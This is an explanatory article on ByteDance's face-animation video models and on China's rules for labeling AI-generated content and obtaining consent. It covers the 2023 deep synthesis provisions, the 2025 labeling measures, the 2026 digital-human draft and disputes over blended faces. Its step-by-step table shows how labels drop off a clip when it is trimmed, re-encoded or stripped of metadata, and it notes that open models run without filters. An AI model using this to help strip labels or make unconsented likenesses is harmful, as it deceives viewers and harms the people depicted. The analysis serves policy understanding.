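More sellers mean more places where a rule might be weak or badly enforced. Volcano Engine opened Seedance 2.5 to outside programmers on 7 August 2026, a week after the launch. Six other platforms offered it at the same time, according to *字节Seedance 2.5视频模型API上线，原生支持30秒视频直出* (2026), by the technology desk of the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网科技). Volcano Engine also cut the price of a smaller version of Seedance 2.0 to as little as 0.2 yuan a second, or 12 yuan (less than two dollars) a minute. ByteDance could require every reseller to use its strictest face check, but this would make the model less attractive to the businesses that pay for it.

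Even if ByteDance controlled its own models perfectly, fraudsters could still use open ones. Viewers in the DF26 study usually missed fakes made with HunyuanVideo 1.5, Wan 2.2 and LTX 2.3, all of which users can download and run without any filter. A minute of video from LTX 2.3 costs around $1.80 in rented computing, compared with about $10 for OmniHuman-1.5 at EvoLink's price. A fraudster with some technical skill has little reason to choose a more expensive service that keeps records.

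This objection applies less to people without that skill, such as a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate and will use whatever app is at hand. Restrictions also matter while ByteDance is ahead. If OmniHuman-2.0 is as good as the LongCat raters judged, restricting it withholds a capability that competitors do not yet offer, although this benefit lasts only until an open model catches up.

ByteDance's safeguards most help people who are already well known. Filters can recognise Tom Cruise, and studios can send letters on his behalf. On 20 November 2026 TikTok introduced a tool for finding and reporting AI-generated content that uses a person's image without consent. CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) describes it as open to politicians and accounts with many followers. Private people without a large following cannot use it, though they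 are the most exposed to models that need only one picture.

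## The Chinese regulator's position: label synthetic people and require consent

Chinese law gives private people the same protection against deepfakes as celebrities, at least on paper. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, wants companies to label AI-made people so that viewers know they are synthetic. It also wants anyone who animates a real person to get that person's consent first. Two sets of rules and a mandatory technical standard already apply. Another set, written for digital humans, was still a draft in late 2026.

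### The rules in force

The regulator's provisions on deep synthesis took effect on 10 January 2023. Deep synthesis is its term for using AI to make text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The provisions cover services offered within China. If a service generates or swaps faces, or controls a person's pose, and the result might mislead the public, the provider must label the result conspicuously. Such services clearly include a tool that turns a photograph and a recording into a video of a person talking.

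Under the consent rule, a company that lets users edit faces or voices must prompt them to inform anyone whose face or voice they edit and obtain that person's "separate consent", meaning consent to this particular use. The provisions don't require the company to check that users did so. A declaration like the one Venice asks for would probably be enough, and Jimeng's live recording goes further than the rule requires.

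The provisions did not specify where in a video the label should go or what a platform should do with clips made elsewhere. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies specified both in the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 March 2025. The measures took effect on 1 September together with the standard, GB 45438-2025.

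The measures came out less than six weeks after the OmniHuman-1 preprint, but they were not a response to it. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that the draft dates from September 2024 and that a technical guide from August 2023 already contained similar requirements.

An explicit label is one that viewers can see or hear. Providers must label a video on its opening frame and around the player, and may add more labels in the middle and at the end. (The English translation in Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* has "or" between the opening frame and the player, but the Chinese text beside it has "and".) Any file that users download must also contain an explicit label. Xiong writes in *The Label Mandate* that the standard sets a minimum size of 5% of the image height, and that the label must stay on screen or keep reappearing. The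 measures, however, make labels after the opening optional.

An implicit label is a machine-readable mark in the metadata at the head of the file. It must state that the content is AI-generated and give the provider's name or code and a number for that piece of content. An investigator could in principle use the number and the provider's logs to find the account that made a clip. The measures encourage invisible watermarks but do not require them. In a Q&A that Geopolitechs also translates, the regulator explained that watermarks were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs.

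Platforms have to check what users upload and put a notice beside it. The legal blog Inside Privacy calls the three resulting categories confirmed, possible and suspected:

| What the platform finds | Category | What the notice tells viewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| an implicit label in the metadata | confirmed | the content is AI-generated |
| no implicit label, but the user declares AI use | possible | the content may be AI-generated |
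| no implicit label or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | suspected | the platform suspects that the content is AI-generated |

In all three cases the platform also writes its own name or code and a content number into the metadata.

Users can ask for a file without an explicit label, which an advertising agency might want before editing. The provider may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user becomes responsible for labeling. The provider must also keep, for at least six months, a record of who received the file. The implicit label stays in the file. Before publishing the video, the user must declare that it is AI-made and add an explicit label.

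The 2025 measures ban "maliciously" deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools for doing so. The 2023 provisions ban removal by technical means and do not mention malice, so they may also cover someone who removes a label without meaning to deceive.

### One clip on its way out of China

Suppose a user in China animates a colleague's photo with a ByteDance tool, posts the clip on Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), and someone else copies it to a foreign platform.

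| Step | Duty under Chinese rules | How the label can disappear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user uploads the photograph | ByteDance prompts the user to get the colleague's consent | there is no label yet |
| The tool makes the clip | ByteDance adds explicit labels and an implicit one | the notice around the player is part of the app, not of the file |
| The user downloads it | the file must contain an explicit label, unless the user asked for one without | the user trims the opening or never adds the missing label |
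| The user posts it on Douyin | the user declares AI use; Douyin checks the file and adds a notice | an editing program has dropped the metadata, the user says nothing and Douyin's detector misses the clip |
| Someone re-encodes it | nobody may maliciously remove the labels | the new file lacks the old metadata, and cropping removes a mark at the edge |
| That person posts it abroad | the Chinese measures do not bind a platform that operates only outside China | the platform may not recognise a Chinese label even if it survives |

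Douyin's check works best on unaltered files. Once the metadata is gone, Douyin depends on the user's honesty or on detection software.

After a video is re-encoded, the only required label likely to remain is the one in the picture, which the rules require only at the start. Someone who starts watching halfway through, or sees a ten-second excerpt, may get no warning.

Even if a label stays attached to a video, other platforms may not detect it. *China and Spain introduce AI generated content labelling requirements*, by the media standards body IPTC, describes the property that Meta, Apple, Google and others use to identify AI-made files. The Chinese rules use a different label, so a foreign platform that checks only for the IPTC property would miss it. ByteDance also adds Content Credentials and an invisible watermark to Seedance videos made through CapCut, but the Chinese measures do not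 require either.

### The 2026 draft on digital humans

On 3 April 2026 the regulator published draft measures that would close part of this gap. Companies, users and platforms would have to keep a conspicuous label containing the words "digital human" on screen the whole time the figure appears. Trimming the opening of a video would no longer remove the label, and people who join a livestream late would still see it.

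The draft defines a digital virtual human as a virtual figure that imitates human appearance, is driven by a real person or by computation, and has features such as a voice, behaviour or the ability to interact. A talking photograph seems to fit this definition, although the drafters were probably thinking of livestream hosts and virtual customer-service staff.

Huang Chunlin, a lawyer who analysed the draft for retailers, writes that any organisation or person using someone's sensitive personal information to model a digital human would need that person's separate consent. The 2023 provisions only require the tool's provider to remind users to get consent. Huang adds that because people may withdraw their consent, contracts need to settle what then happens to finished videos and the model's parameters.

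GDN Online reports that the draft would also ban using digital humans to get around identity checks. A bank that asks a customer to look into the camera and turn their head relies on the same kind of evidence as Jimeng's live recording.

Most fines would be small for a company of ByteDance's size. CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) lists fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or a refusal to correct a violation, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for violations that endanger people's life or health and cause harm. The draft also allows suspension of the service, which would cost a large company far more. CTILS also objects that the draft gives small platforms nearly the same duties as large ones.

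The consultation closed on 6 May 2026. Three months later, the law professor Chen Bing was still urging the government to bring the measures into effect soon. The regulator does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

### What labels and consent can achieve

The best argument for labels is that viewers cannot reliably spot fakes themselves. Participants in the DF26 study missed nearly half of the fakes even though they were looking for them. Zhou Jiahai of the Supreme People's Court made a similar point in Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026): "We cannot expect every consumer to become an expert at spotting deception."

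Labels also help platforms avoid some of the problems with detectors. Reading metadata takes little computing power and works on videos from new generators as well as old ones, provided the generator's owner complies. It should flag very few genuine videos, unless someone forges a label.

But a label only lets viewers know what they are watching. During the 2024 National Day holiday, videos with a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs. In some, he appeared to swear. An "AI-generated" label would have stopped people from believing that he said these things, but the videos would still have mocked him. A sexual deepfake does much more serious harm to the person it depicts, even when it is labeled. The consent rule protects people in these cases, and it applies however clearly the maker labels the video.

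The Supreme People's Court strengthened that protection on 7 September 2026, when it issued guidelines that bar anyone from using AI to create or distribute a recognisable replica of another person's face or voice without consent. A company may be liable if it learns that its system has produced infringing content and fails to act in time. A user who deliberately prompts a system to produce such content may also be liable.

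Fraudsters do not label their fakes. Someone who runs LTX 2.3 on a rented chip has no provider to add a label or keep a log. If the clip is posted on Douyin, the platform has to detect it without a label, and the detectors tested on DF26 did badly on generators they had not seen in training. A platform may never check a fake sent in a private message or shown on a video call.

Labels could even help someone who uses unlabeled AI video to deceive people. If nearly all other AI video is labeled, viewers may start to assume that an unlabeled video is real.

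Police could punish people who deceive the public even before the labeling measures existed. On 10 March 2025 a man named Xu used an app's AI feature to write a false story about a celebrity's gambling losses. Within four days the Ministry of Public Security announced its findings, and he received eight days' detention. Labels help more when the maker isn't trying to deceive anyone, such as when an advertisement circulates without its context.

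The weakness of metadata was a known trade-off for keeping compliance costs low. The regulator made metadata labels compulsory, though they are easily lost, and left watermarks, which may be more durable, to companies' discretion. The standard reserves metadata fields for checking whether a label is intact, but these don't help once all the metadata is gone. Requiring watermarks would help with re-encoded clips if the watermarks survive in practice, but it wouldn't help with open models whose users can switch them off.

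### Compliance since September 2025

The large platforms prepared for the deadline. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that Douyin requires creators to declare AI use and adds a cautionary tag when its own tools detect undeclared AI content. According to Yicai Global's *China's New AI Content Labeling Rules Take Effect*, the video site Bilibili told users about the rules through announcements, pop-ups and explanatory videos.

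These steps show that the platforms built labeling systems, but not how often those systems work. In February 2026, more than five months after the rules took effect, Xiaohongshu users were still complaining about unlabeled videos that impersonated public figures. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified during the year, partly because of the labeling rules. This might mean that violations were common or just that officials were looking harder. Nobody seems to have published the most useful figure, the share of AI-made videos that reach viewers with a label.

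Other evidence also points to problems with consent, including on ByteDance's own services. In August 2026 its short-drama app Hongguo announced a campaign against overused AI faces and unauthorised material, according to *China's short-drama platform begins to curb AI's 'one-face-fits-all' problem* (Lu, 2026). In November the actress Zhao Liying reportedly sued Hongguo's operator and its parent company, Douyin, over the use of her likeness. *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse* (Li, 2026) names five other actors with similar disputes.

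Price helps to explain why producers skip consent. Some platforms now let people license their faces for AI videos by uploading photographs, verifying their identity and signing an agreement on permitted uses. Li (2026) reports in *Rent your face for AI dramas?* that an ordinary person's face can cost about 100 yuan for one short video, and a professional actor's several thousand. For a two-minute video, even a 100-yuan face costs about four times as much as generating the footage at Seedance's lowest price of 12 yuan a minute. Still, producers can get consent through these platforms if they are willing to pay for it.

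### Peng Yuchang and the blended face

A consent rule works only if people can tell whose consent a video needs. On 21 November 2026 users of the social network Weibo began discussing an AI-made short film in which an intern calls himself a "scapegoat". Many thought the character's face, manner and voice came from the actor Peng Yuchang. That evening Peng's studio stated that he had never authorised anyone to use his face for AI training or blending. 中华网's *换脸还没消停 “AI融脸”又来了 彭昱畅遭遇侵权风波* (2026) reports that the studio demanded that the makers delete the material and that platforms set up filters to block it. A label would not have resolved his complaint, since viewers already took the character to be AI-made.

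To blend faces, software first converts each one into a list of numbers that describe its features. It then takes a weighted average,

f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃, where the weights add up to 1,

and a generator draws a new face from the result. Suppose a producer gives Peng a weight of 0.6 and two strangers 0.2 each. The Chinese rules then give different answers about whose consent the producer needed:

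- The 2023 provisions refer to the person whose face a user edits. It is unclear whether that describes any of the three, because the software has drawn a new face.
- The Supreme Court's guidelines protect people who are recognisable in the result. That probably means Peng alone.
- The 2026 draft would require consent from anyone whose sensitive data went into the figure. If the producer used photographs of all three, all three would have to agree.

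The producer might also have used no photograph. Yang Jinwei of the Beijing company RealAI told the media that creators can define a face through text prompts and settings. In that case, the draft's consent rule might not apply, although Peng could still object to a recognisable likeness.

This makes recognisability the most workable test for someone famous. The lawyer Wu Xiaolin sums up the court's standard as "identifiable equals infringement" in Chen (2026), *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes*. Another lawyer, Li Yunkai, told Jiang that the likeness need not be exact as long as ordinary people can identify the person, and that comments under a video can serve as evidence; Peng has many such comments.

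Platforms will find the test harder to automate. Yang says some creators keep enough resemblance for viewers to recognise a star while changing the details that software compares with original photographs. The filters that Peng's studio demanded could therefore miss the videos it objects to. Zhang Peng, a researcher at Nanjing Normal University, suggests that platforms also keep databases of authorised uses. These would let a producer show a licence for a face, but they wouldn't help the maker of a wholly invented character, who would have no licence.

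The test also protects people less if the public does not know them. In August 2026 an actress trying to build a career in Beijing complained that the lead character of an AI drama closely matched her portrait photographs. The producers denied it and took her to court, according to 华龙网's *北漂女演员身陷AI融脸"罗生门* (2026). If few viewers know her face, few can identify her in their comments, and the best evidence may be the producers' record of which pictures they used.
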